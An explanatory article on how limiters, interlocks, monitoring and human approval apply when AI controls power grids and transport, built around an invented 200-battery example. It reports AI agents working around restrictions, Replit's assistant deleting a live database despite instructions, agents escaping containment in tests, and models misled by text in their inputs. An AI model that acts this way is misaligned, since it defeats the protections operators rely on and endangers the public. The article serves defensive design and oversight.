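# Speed limiters, interlocks and monitoring for AI that controls power grids and transport

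## How grids and transport are controlled, and what safety devices do

Speed limiters, interlocks, monitoring and access controls are safeguards that keep machinery from doing harm when its operator or control computer makes a mistake. Railways began fitting interlocks in the nineteenth century, and similar devices now protect factories, warehouses, power stations and electricity grids. Operational technology is the engineers' term for the computers and devices that measure and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. Some utilities and transport companies have started to add artificial intelligence to their operational technology. An AI controller is a machine-learning system, possibly built on a language model, whose outputs change settings or switch equipment. Whether the old safeguards still work under such a controller depends on what each of them does. A forklift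 is simple enough to illustrate them all.

### Four protections on a forklift

A forklift weighs several tonnes and often works a few metres from people on foot. Its first protection is a limiter on travel speed. A limiter is a device that caps a quantity, or how fast that quantity can change, whatever command the controller sends. OptaSpeed, a product in Forkliftaction's *Access Control & Safety Solutions for your Material Handling Fleet*, lets a warehouse set a maximum forward speed that drivers can't exceed by pressing the pedal harder. Hyster's *Do more than humanly possible* describes setting a lower cap for new recruits than for experienced drivers.

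An interlock makes one action impossible unless stated conditions hold. The usual forklift example is a switch under the seat. On machines from Cat Lift Trucks, leaving the seat disengages the drive and the hydraulics that raise the forks, and the system includes an automatic parking brake. Stand-up trucks instead have a dead-man pedal that cuts the power when the driver steps off it, according to the dealer Conger. Cutting the power does not necessarily stop a truck. One truck listed on DirectIndustry, an online product catalogue, also blocks driving and lifting when the driver gets up, but it could keep rolling on a slope because, according to the listing, the system is not meant to brake the vehicle.

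Drivers sometimes bypass interlocks because they find them inconvenient. The system described in Adaptalift's *Track your impacts with real-time replay* therefore checks the sequence of signals from the seat and seatbelt, alerts management to tampering and keeps the truck from starting.

Monitoring measures and reports what the machine is doing, and leaves the response to someone or something else. Forkliftaction's supplier offers a shock sensor that sends an alert with the direction and force of a collision. Some systems can act as both monitors and limiters. The driver-assistance system in Hyster-Yale's *Safety awareness* either warns the driver or adjusts the truck's performance, depending on conditions.

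The last is access control, which determines who may give commands. A driver may need an electronic key, a swipe card, a PIN or a fingerprint. One Jungheinrich truck combines this with an interlock. According to its manual, the truck operates only when the driver is in the seat and someone has switched it on with a key or code. Access control does not constrain what an authorised driver does next, which is the purpose of the other three.

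Railways and grids have all four, though the devices look quite different.

| Protection | On a railway | In a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter | An onboard computer cuts power and then brakes if the train exceeds its permitted speed | A setting in a battery's power electronics caps its output, or how quickly its output may change |
| Interlock | Signalling logic holds a signal at red unless the movable rails ahead lie in the right position | A lock stops crews from earthing a line (connecting it to the ground for repair) until switches have isolated it |
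| Monitoring | Trackside sensors raise an alarm when an axle bearing runs hot | Control-room screens show power flows, voltages and alarms |
| Access control | The driver needs a key to the cab, and signallers log in to their workstations | Operators log in to the control system, and padlocks secure switches in the field |

### Control and protection

The control system runs the equipment. It moves pallets, keeps trains to their timetable or sets the output of each power station. Protection acts only when the equipment reaches a limit, and it overrides the control system's commands. A protection layer is any device or system, separate from the controller, that prevents or limits harm when control goes wrong. Many layers work by a trip, which automatically takes the equipment to a safe state once it crosses a limit. A safe state is one the equipment can stay in without causing harm, such as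 a forklift at a standstill.

An automated metro train has separate onboard systems for driving and for safety. The driving system accelerates and brakes to keep the train on time. The safety system works out the highest speed from which the train could still stop before the next obstruction, and applies the emergency brake if the train goes faster. Engineers keep the safety system small and put most of their proof and testing into it, because a fault there could kill passengers, whereas a fault in the driving system might give them a jerky ride or a late arrival.

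Grid operators use software that gathers measurements from substations and sends commands back to them. Protective relays in the substations measure the current on a line and, if it indicates a short circuit, open a circuit breaker, often within about a tenth of a second. They act without a command from the control room because nobody there could react in time to give one. Other relays measure the grid's frequency and disconnect blocks of customers if it falls too far.

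A protection layer is separate to the extent that it has its own sensors, logic and means of acting. Some forklift speed caps would not be very separate. If the cap is just a number stored in the computer that also drives the motor, a single fault in that computer can make both the cap and the motor control fail.

Safe states are also harder to find in a grid than in a warehouse, where a parked forklift harms nobody. Disconnecting a power line shifts its load onto other lines. Disconnecting customers harms them, but operators accept that harm because a general blackout would be worse.

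### What a grid has to keep in balance

Power lines store almost no energy, so the power that generators and batteries feed into a grid has to match what customers and losses take out, second by second. A mismatch changes the grid's frequency. Large grids run on alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction, and the frequency is the number of complete cycles per second. It is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and much of the world, and 60 Hz in North America.

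Conventional generators spin in step with the grid's alternating current. If a million kettles go on at once, the generators deliver more electrical power than their turbines supply. The difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency drops across the whole grid. Too much supply raises the frequency. Automatic controls correct small errors within seconds by adjusting turbine valves or battery output. If the frequency falls far, generators start to disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can cause the grid to collapse.

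The more energy the rotors hold, the more slowly the frequency changes and the more time there is to respond. Engineers express this stored energy as an inertia constant, the number of seconds for which a generator's rotational energy alone could supply its full rated output.

Even when supply and demand balance and the grid sits at exactly 50 Hz, a line can overheat. Line loading is the power a line carries compared with the most it can carry safely. Current heats the metal, and a hot line expands and sags towards trees and the ground. Operators cannot simply send power down a chosen route, because it divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. When one line trips, its share moves to the others almost at once, which may overload a second line and trip it too.

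Limits on frequency, line loading and voltage define the grid's safe operating envelope, the set of equipment states in which engineers expect no harm. A forklift also has a safe operating envelope, made up of speeds, loads and turning angles.

### Where AI sits today

Utilities use AI mostly for forecasting and inspection. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a March 2026 talk for Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, listed the real operational uses as demand forecasting, drone inspection of power lines, estimates of line capacity and equipment health, and tracking vegetation growth near lines. An April 2026 survey of executives at 60 US utilities by the consultancy Deloitte similarly found that the most mature uses were inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*. *Machine Learning Curves*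 (Walton, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that MIT and the Texas grid operator ERCOT were also working on machine learning for planning new grid connections.

Dziho also built a small demonstration model that helps show why people still check the results. It predicted which points on a 180-point network were likely to have voltage problems, and it was right on 84% of the test cases but missed 5 of the 21 points that were really at risk. Its predictions might be quite helpful as a list for an engineer to review, but they would be poor as a network's only protection against voltage problems.

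At the next level, AI advises operators. The clearest example is at CAISO, the California grid operator, where AI agents now review requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, says the system checks more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers keep the final authority. These are the vendor's claims, since Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which sells the software. In March 2026, EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, showed a language-model assistant for grid alarms that takes operators' questions in plain English. Its latest version adds basic suggested actions, according to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes real-time recommendations, with operators making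 the decisions.

Direct control is much rarer. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) reports that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation because of safety. It gives one working example, an Entergy Louisiana system that reads smart-meter data, automatically reroutes power and isolates problems, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. It is hard to know how many of these were prevented by AI control, because the system also predicts which transformers are about to fail so that the utility can replace them early, and the total does not separate the outages prevented in each way.

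There are a few other signs that the energy industry is adopting AI. According to a headline in Industrial News' *Utilities get the message about innovation and AI shows survey*, DEWA, Dubai's utility, and Siemens Energy are entering the second stage of an AI plant-controller project. S&P Global describes a 2026 survey in which energy companies had invested faster than other industries in autonomous, agentic AI. The survey only somewhat weakens the picture of a cautious industry, since these agents may be handling paperwork rather than operating equipment such as circuit breakers.

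Driverless transport does not necessarily use AI. Lille's metro has run without drivers since 1983, and the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains in Western Australia, but both use conventional programmed logic. So do older driverless warehouse trucks, which follow wires or markers in the floor, though newer ones are starting to use machine learning. There seems to be little evidence of a learned system directly commanding main-line trains.

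So direct control by AI looks like a small share of the total, though there seems to be no good public figure for it. Verdantix's *Market Insight* says only that adoption "remains limited in real-time autonomous control". Better data may come from New York, where the utility regulator decided in September 2026 to make utilities report twice a year on how they use AI and what kind of model they use. The first reports were due within 60 days, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

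### An invented example: 200 batteries

Stewart and colleagues mention dispatching hundreds of batteries as a task for AI. In an invented example that helps explain the safeguards, an AI controller dispatches 200 grid batteries, setting when each one charges or discharges and at what power. Each battery can charge or discharge at up to 5 megawatts (MW), so the fleet can deliver up to 1,000 MW, about as much as a large nuclear reactor.

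The batteries connect to a 50 Hz grid. The generators running on it have a combined rating of 30 gigavolt-amperes (GVA), roughly equivalent to gigawatts here, and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Their rotors therefore hold 30 × 4 = 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy.

One 5 MW battery has little effect on this grid, because 5 MW is one six-thousandth of the generators' rating. All 200 batteries together equal one-thirtieth of that rating. With a single bad decision, the AI could switch them all from full charging to full discharging, a change of 2,000 MW, or one-fifteenth of the rating.

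The batteries' location also matters. If 40 of them share one power line, the AI could tell those 40 to discharge fully and another 40 elsewhere to charge fully. The two groups would nearly cancel out, so the frequency would barely change, but the shared line would take on an extra 200 MW, which might overload it.

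## What changes when the controller is an AI

A badly written conventional program could give the 200 batteries the same harmful orders as an AI, and engineers have always built protections against controller mistakes. But they chose and tested those protections for certain kinds of mistakes. An AI controller can make other kinds, and how far it departs from what engineers expect depends on the type of AI.

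A narrow trained controller is a model that has learned one task from data, such as choosing battery outputs from prices, forecasts and measurements. A language-model agent uses software tools in a loop, in which it issues a command, reads the result and generates the next step. It may also store notes between tasks. The table compares both with an ordinary program and a human operator on six assumptions that safety engineers have traditionally made about controllers.

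| Assumption | Ordinary program | Human operator | Narrow trained controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are random or traceable to a specification | Traceable to a line of code or a requirement | Partly traceable, to training, fatigue or a bad procedure | Repeatable, but with no faulty line to find | Hard to trace, and may vary from run to run |
| Engineers can estimate the failure rate | With difficulty | Roughly, from records of similar work | Yes, while inputs resemble the test data | Only for the version and tasks in the test |
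| It behaves the same tomorrow | Yes, until someone changes it | No, but people vary in familiar ways | Yes, until retraining, but the grid around it changes | Not if its model, prompt, tools or stored notes change |
| Separate units fail separately | Copies fail together | Mostly, apart from shared training and procedures | Copies fail together | Copies fail together, and different models share many errors |
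| It does not search for gaps in its limits | True, except for optimisers | False: some drivers defeat seat switches | Often false during training | False: it can search while it works |
| Inputs cannot talk it into something | True, though false data can mislead it | False | True, though false data can mislead it | False |

### Random faults, design faults and failure rates

Relay contacts wear out with use, and a manufacturer can test thousands of relays to learn how often they fail. Software doesn't wear out, but a design fault in it causes a failure whenever the same circumstances recur, until somebody changes the design. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses this distinction to argue that hardware reliability methods don't suit machine learning, because they assume that parts have a clear function and fail at random. With ordinary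 software, engineers can trace a failure to a line of code, and then to a requirement that the programmer misread or that nobody wrote.

A narrow trained controller usually gives the same output for the same input, so it does not fail at random as hardware can. But its errors come from the training data and from thousands or millions of learned numbers, so engineers cannot fix them by correcting a faulty line of code. Retraining might remove one error and introduce another.

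Engineers can still estimate the probability of such failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a learned sign detector that feeds an emergency-braking system. The detector is deterministic, but the analysis treats each missed sign as a random failure with a constant probability, because it models the images reaching the detector as a random sample. The estimate is reliable only if that sample represents the images the detector meets in operation. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) points out that trained components often fail when operating data shift away from the training data. For the batteries, an engineer could learn little from an error rate measured over three mild winters about how the controller would perform in the first severe cold snap, when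 a mistake would probably do the most harm.

Language-model agents can produce different results on the same task from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by giving agents the same task several times. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since engineers can plan around a predictable failure. At 90% success the score is only 0.64, and at 50% it is zero. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date, but a model's rank on a capability test still seems a poor guide to how consistently it will behave.

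An AI controller has no specification, and published incidents don't make up for the lack of one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) notes that calculating a failure rate requires a record of the exposure, such as the number of task-hours or tool calls, as well as a count of failures. Human operators have no specification either, but employers have decades of records of people doing similar jobs.

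### The same controller tomorrow

A relay that passes its test in spring will normally behave the same way in autumn. A trained controller's parameters may not change either, but the grid does, as new solar farms connect and customers buy electric cars. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural networks are very sensitive to small changes in the pattern of their inputs and often fail to detect situations they can't handle. An experienced operator might at least notice that the readings look unusual.

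Retraining a model on new data can erase what it learned from the old data, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A version that copes well with new solar farms may therefore do worse in a cold snap than last year's version.

An AI agent has more parts that can change than a conventional controller does. A supplier may update the model, or an engineer may reword the prompt or add a tool. Even without these changes, stored notes from one day can alter what the agent does the next. Pan and colleagues therefore treat test results as evidence about one exact configuration. After any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow, they want engineers to document the change and retest whatever it affects.

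### Two hundred batteries, one model

Engineers often make systems more reliable by duplicating equipment. If two devices each fail once in 100 occasions, and fail independently, both fail only once in 10,000. Duplicating a program doesn't protect against design faults in the same way, because every copy has the same bug.

Giving each battery in the fleet its own AI controller adds little safety if all 200 controllers run the same model. They could all respond to the same price spike with the same mistake, producing a single 1,000 MW error instead of 200 small ones that partly cancel. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the general problem that agents built on one model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs.

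Using different models helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities independently wrote the same missile-defence program. On a million test cases, their versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed an acceptance test. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the shared errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

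Redundancy still helped. The average version failed on 387 of the million inputs, while a majority vote among three versions failed on 131 on average, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if failures had been independent, two versions in an average trio would have failed together on fewer than one of the million inputs. Voting therefore removed about two-thirds of the failures, while a designer who assumed independence would have expected it to remove nearly all of them.

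More capable models may be more likely to fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make similar mistakes. Neither result comes from a grid, but a utility that buys its dispatch AI from one company and an AI checker from another should probably not assume that the two will fail independently.

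Different models can also share an external source of error. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives the example of shared telemetry (measurements sent back from equipment). If the dispatch AI and its checker both read the line loading from the same broken meter, both can approve the same overload. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections together. It would happen just as easily if the checker were an ordinary program.

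### Gaps in the limits and instructions in the inputs

An optimiser in effect looks for ways around a limit, which most programs do not do. Suppose the operator caps the change in the battery fleet's total output but forgets to limit the load on the power line that 40 of the batteries share. An optimiser built to earn money may find it profitable to discharge those 40 while charging 40 elsewhere, which can overload the line without reaching the cap. This requires no malice or machine learning, but a controller that learns by trial and error can find the same gap during training and then use it every day.

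A language-model agent can search while it works, and it has a wider range of actions than an optimiser. An optimiser chooses numbers for variables that an engineer has defined, whereas an agent with general software tools might edit a file, call another program or ask a colleague's agent to send the command. If the cap is stored in a file the agent can edit, the agent can change the cap.

Developers want some of this searching. Rabanser and colleagues count it as a sign of robustness when an agent meets a tool error and retries or falls back on another method. This is sensible if a weather service has timed out, but dangerous if the "error" is an interlock blocking a command to close a switch. An agent may not distinguish the two unless its designers have made blocked commands look different from faults. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal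 use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact. These cases are evidence that agents look for other routes, but because they involved websites rather than relays, they are only weak evidence about whether agents would find a way past well-built physical protection.

People also look for ways around safeguards, which is why Adaptalift's forklift system checks for tampering with the seat switch. But a driver who bypasses the switch affects only one truck, while software that finds a gap in the battery controls could use it at 200 sites within seconds.

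The last assumption is that a controller won't mistake other text for an instruction. A conventional dispatch program may act on a false measurement, but a sentence in a comment field has no effect on it. A language model receives both comments and orders as text, so it might treat an old maintenance note saying that a limit is suspended as though the suspension still applied. Pan and colleagues give a similar example with no attacker, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Deliberate attacks make this problem worse and are one reason to restrict what text reaches the agent.

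Written instructions don't reliably restrain an AI controller. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An instruction such as "Never exceed 300 MW" in a prompt is only a request, so a limiter has to work even when the controller ignores it.

### What stays the same

A mechanical governor on a steam engine has weights that swing outwards as the shaft speeds up, closing the steam valve. It responds to speed, regardless of who opened the throttle. A protective relay likewise responds to current, whether the excess comes from an AI, a tired operator or a tree on the line. Neither device takes in text, so an AI controller cannot persuade either one not to act.

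The fastest controls in a grid can share this property. Gazos and colleagues studied microgrids, small grids that can disconnect from the main one and run alone. In these microgrids, local controllers act in under a second on their own measurements, without communications. A battery's power electronics could likewise stop it from charging when the frequency falls, even if the AI has just ordered it to charge.

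Relays have two limitations as a safeguard. First, many modern relays are small computers, and engineers can change their trip settings over a network. A relay with a setting ten times too high still works the same way whoever gave the command, but it no longer protects much. Second, relays respond only to the quantities they measure. If the AI discharges the battery fleet all afternoon because prices are high, the batteries will be empty when demand peaks in the evening. No relay will operate, because frequency, voltage and line loading stay within their limits.

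### Design principles from microgrids

Gazos and colleagues, a team of sociologists and computer scientists, have proposed principles for adding AI to infrastructure. They describe a system by five features: how complex its interactions are, how tightly its parts are coupled (how quickly one event forces the next), whether control sits at one point or many, how much conditions and equipment change, and how well the controllers can adapt. They then recommend five countermeasures, which matter most where several AI modules interact:

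- Map how the AI modules and other components depend on each other, and keep monitoring it.
- Balance a central controller, which has data on the whole system, against local devices that respond quickly.
- Provide substitutes, such as a conventionally programmed controller that can take over from the AI.
- Give the system a way to stop in a reasonable manner, so that people can examine what happened before anyone retrains the model.
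- Before retraining, check whether the operating goals have changed.

A project team is meant to begin with a four-step review. The team first identifies the controllers that AI might replace and maps how they interact. It then asks whether AI would plausibly improve at least one of the five features and, if not, what the real reason for using AI is. Next, it rates the system on each feature. Finally, it works out which features the design can influence.

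Applying the review to the 200 batteries does reveal real problems. The real reason for using AI there may well be trading income, in which case the team should not count a safety benefit against the added risk. Mapping the dependencies could show that when an AI forecast underestimates evening demand, an AI dispatcher will sell too much energy in the afternoon as a result, even though each module works roughly as designed. Gazos and colleagues found no discussion of such interactions between AI modules in research on microgrids. The advice on local control is also sound, since it supports keeping the frequency response inside each battery.

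Stopping is harder than the list implies. If the fleet is discharging at full power and stops suddenly, the grid loses 1,000 MW of supply. The batteries need to ramp down on a planned schedule while another source replaces their output.

It is also unclear what should trigger the stop. According to the paper, an AI controller should hand over to people when events go beyond its boundaries, but neural networks often fail to detect when this has happened. The trigger therefore has to be outside the AI. As a substitute for the AI, the paper suggests either a conventional controller or handing the task to all the local controllers, but the second option would not work if the local controllers ran copies of the model that had just failed.

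The evidence behind the principles is fairly thin. They come from organisational theories of accidents and a desk study of microgrid research up to July 2022, most of it simulations and experiments, so nobody has shown that following them reduces accidents. The study also covers only narrow AI and assumes that AI controllers cannot produce truly novel actions, because they depend entirely on the history of the system. The paper treats this as a weakness, since an AI could not improvise in an emergency as a good operator can. If true, it would also reassure someone designing limits, because the controller would not invent a new way around them. The assumption may be fair for a load forecaster, but it does not hold for a language-model agent that can write and run its own code.

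### Is external protection enough?

One answer is to treat the AI as another untrusted controller. In a similar approach, Pan and colleagues would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but give it only the authority of an untrusted service account (a software login with few permissions) and subject its actions to independent checks that it cannot waive.

The best argument for this approach is that engineers don't have to predict what the AI will do. The batteries' hardware limits the largest possible swing to 2,000 MW, whatever the AI computes. Engineers can work out whether the grid survives that swing, and fit limiters if it would not, without estimating how likely the AI is to order it. They can also test a simple relay far more thoroughly than a model, and the results stay valid when a supplier updates the model. Pan and colleagues note that ordinary safeguards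 were reduced or disabled when agents escaped containment in cybersecurity tests.

The opposing view is that a capable system pursuing a goal can find states that the designers never listed, or can affect the protection itself. If each of the fleet's 200 batteries can charge, idle or discharge, there are 3²⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁵. Nobody can examine them all, so engineers group them into the hazards they can think of. A random fault is unlikely to produce a rare harmful pattern, but a controller seeking profit may produce it repeatedly if it makes money. Any reliability calculation that assumes demands on the protection are rare would then be invalid.

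A line relay needs no list of patterns, because it trips on any pattern that overloads the line. Defenders of external protection can fairly cite this for line overloads, but it does not help with the empty batteries at the evening peak or with a harmful state that no device measures. A trip also moves the load to other lines, which can overload them.

The worry about the protection itself seems stronger still, because its separation from the controller tends to erode. Engineers connect the relays to the network to save site visits, or leave a maintenance bypass in place after the job. The utility may start using the same family of models to write and review relay settings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) concludes that diversity in groups of software validators "must be measured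 rather than assumed", and the same advice would suit a substation.

The disagreement over whether external protection is sufficient is smaller for some devices than for others. A hard-wired relay with its own sensor and no network connection does seem sufficient against the hazard it measures, but a cap stored on the AI's own server, or a command check that runs on a similar model, does not. Most real installations probably lie somewhere between, and engineers have to build, inspect and maintain their independence from the AI.

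To help judge whether external protection is enough for a particular grid, testers could connect real relays to a simulation of it and give a capable agent a goal that rewards it for crossing the limits. The case for trusting external protection would be stronger if the simulated equipment stayed within its safe operating limits over many varied attempts and inspectors found no way for the agent to reach the relay settings. It would also be stronger if every near miss in service involved a hazard on the designers' original list.

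A near miss in a state that nobody had listed would be evidence for the opposite view. So would relays operating more often under the AI than under the old program in similar conditions, an agent changing a setting or leaving a bypass in place, or an AI and its checker being wrong on the same cases more often than expected by chance. A few years without an accident would be weak evidence for either view, unless the operator had also recorded how often the AI pushed the equipment towards its limits.

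## Deciding what the AI may control, under current guidance and law

A utility or transport company has to decide how much authority to give an AI controller before anyone designs a limiter or an interlock, because the protection layers have less to catch when the AI may do less on its own. There are roughly four levels of authority.

| Level | What it gains | What it risks | Time for a person to intervene |
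|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Faster analysis, while people still give every command | Operators follow bad advice, or stop looking for problems the AI hasn't mentioned | As long as the operator would have had without the AI |
| Act after human approval | Less work for operators, who no longer enter each command | Approval becomes a habit | As long as the action can wait |
| Act alone within fixed limits | Speed, and far more decisions than people could make | A gap in the limits causes harm repeatedly until somebody notices | None beforehand. Afterwards, seconds to hours, depending on how tight the limits are |
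| Act alone without fixed limits | Use of the equipment's full range, even in situations nobody planned for | The worst harm the equipment can do | None beforehand, and perhaps only seconds afterwards |

Railways have examples of most of these. Some train drivers use software that recommends energy-saving speeds, which they can ignore. A signaller might approve a computer's proposal to reorder trains after a delay. An automated metro's driving system accelerates and brakes on its own, within limits enforced by a separate safety system. Few railways, if any, let a controller, AI or not, drive trains without such limits.

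A company should set the level separately for each action. The same AI could advise on when to take a power line out of service, a decision that can wait for days, and set battery output on its own. The company should judge the level by what the AI is able to do. If an AI's job is to advise but its login can also send commands, only its instructions keep it from acting on its own.

An approval process needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. If a system carries out each proposal unless somebody objects within a minute, people have only a veto, and the command goes ahead whenever the operator is busy. Leaving the equipment as it is and alerting someone is usually safer, but it can also cause harm, since batteries left discharging at 1,000 MW will eventually run empty. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe default for each kind of proposal in advance.

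### What CISA and its partners recommend

The most relevant official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

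The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can produce plausible but false information. By "safety" they mean physical safety, so the advice plainly covers a language model that decides whether to trip a line or let a crew bypass an interlock.

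Battery dispatch is harder to classify. If separate limiters block every harmful combination of outputs, choosing among the remaining combinations is mostly a commercial decision. Without those limiters, every dispatch command is a safety decision, because nothing else would stop a mistaken command from reaching the grid.

For AI in general, the agencies advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. They cite safety and time delays, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest adding points at which a person steps in. A safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger this intervention.

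The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into that network. This suits an AI that only advises, but one that dispatches batteries needs a path for its commands, which engineers have to restrict separately.

Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. The agencies want operators to set thresholds for this in advance, such as a minimum level of performance for the AI to stay in control. They also want contracts with equipment vendors to let the operator control when AI features are on. This matters because some operational technology now comes with AI built in, so a utility could acquire an AI controller without deciding to.

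The agencies want the company to ask first whether it needs AI or whether an established technology would do the job. A conventional optimiser can dispatch the 200 batteries. If it would earn nearly as much as the AI, the utility should probably use it instead.

The guidance has two main weaknesses. It is voluntary, and its disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements. It is also much more specific about AI that gives advice than about AI that controls equipment. Both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance. In one, a fictional company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and the worst result listed is replacing equipment too early. For an engineer whose AI will send commands every five minutes, the guidance recommends caution but doesn't specify how tight the limits should be.

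### When approval is too slow or means little

Some grid actions can't wait for human approval. Suppose the 200 batteries switch from full discharging to full charging, leaving the grid 2,000 MW short. The frequency initially falls at a rate equal to the normal frequency times the shortage, divided by twice the energy stored in the generators' rotors. With 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, that is 50 × 2 ÷ (2 × 120), or about 0.42 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in about 2.4 seconds, too soon for anyone to read a proposed correction and approve it. Grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers at around 49 Hz.

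This is a good argument for automation, but a weaker one for AI. Relays and the batteries' electronics can respond to frequency without a learned model. Most decisions that an AI might improve allow more time. An overloaded line often takes minutes to become dangerously hot, and there may be hours to correct a plan that leaves too little energy for the evening peak.

The more serious objection is that approval becomes a formality. If the AI updates all 200 batteries every five minutes, it produces 57,600 settings a day, which leaves an operator 1.5 seconds to check each one. The operator could approve each batch as a whole, but a screen that showed only the fleet's total output would not reveal an overload on the line that 40 of the batteries share.

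The same problem could arise with slower decisions. At CAISO, the California grid operator, one reviewer spending two minutes on each of the night's 500 or so outage requests would need almost 17 hours. If reviewers looked only at the requests the AI flags, they would miss whatever it failed to flag.

CISA and its partners recognise part of this problem, warning that staff may rely too much on automation, pay less attention and lose the manual skills they need when it fails. These risks also apply to an AI that only advises, because an operator who has seen many sensible recommendations will probably not study the next one closely.

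Approval still has some value. Even an inattentive reviewer may stop an absurd proposal, and the agencies add that taking part in decisions keeps operators in practice for an emergency. A company can measure this value. Airport scanners sometimes show staff images of fake weapons to check that they are paying attention, and a utility could similarly add deliberately bad proposals to the approval queue, with a block to keep them from reaching the equipment. If reviewers approved most of them, engineers should design the protections as though the AI acted alone.

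### Where the battery AI belongs

The battery AI should act alone within fixed limits, provided it is a narrow trained controller and devices outside it enforce the limits. Only engineers could change those limits. The AI would choose the batteries' outputs every five minutes without asking anyone, and each battery's electronics would handle sudden changes in frequency. A person would approve the plan for the day, including how much energy to hold back for the evening peak, because there are hours to check it.

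Requiring human approval for the five-minute decisions would add little safety, for the reasons above, and might do some harm if engineers relaxed the limits because they trusted the reviewer. Removing the limits might earn more during rare price spikes, but one bad decision could then cause a blackout, which would probably cost far more than the extra income.

This choice fits the CISA guidance reasonably well. The agencies advise operators to limit control without a human, rather than ban it, and people here still decide the plan and the limits. A stricter reader could object that nobody takes part in the individual commands. That objection would be decisive if the engineers could not find limits within which every combination of outputs was safe. The utility should then let the AI only advise, or give it a much smaller fleet, such as twenty batteries, whose combined output could swing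 by at most 200 MW.

A language-model agent should have less authority, because it is less predictable and easier to mislead. It could draft the daily plan and explain it to the person who approves it, but it should not send commands to the batteries. Better test results could justify more authority later, but there seems to be little reason to grant it at the start when a narrower model can do the five-minute dispatch.

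### American laws and bills

No law in the American examples here would force the utility to make that choice. Montana came closest to requiring a way to return control from AI to humans. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applied whenever AI controlled critical infrastructure, in whole or in part. The deployer (the organisation using the AI) had to be able to disable the AI's control and revert to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It also had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause, and annually test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

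Montana legislators removed all of this before passing the bill, and replaced "shutdown capabilities" in its title with "a risk management policy". The provision now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the deployer develop a reasonable policy that considers a recognised risk framework. The deployer must do this "after deploying the system", but the provision sets no deadline and accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements.

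Even this duty covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. A battery operator could argue that no single five-minute setting is consequential, though 200 such settings together may be.

The act may also make a future shutdown rule harder to defend. Its main purpose is to restrict government limits on computing by requiring them to serve a compelling government interest. The original bill listed shutdown and return to human control as an example of such an interest. The enacted list mentions only a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it would have to do so without that example in the law.

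Ohio's House Bill 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, is similar but slightly stricter in the version that a House committee reported. The operator would have to implement a risk management policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards, and the policy would have to conform to a recognised framework, not just take it into account. Both texts cite an international standard numbered "4200", presumably an error for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. The shared error suggests that one text drew on the other or that both used the same template.

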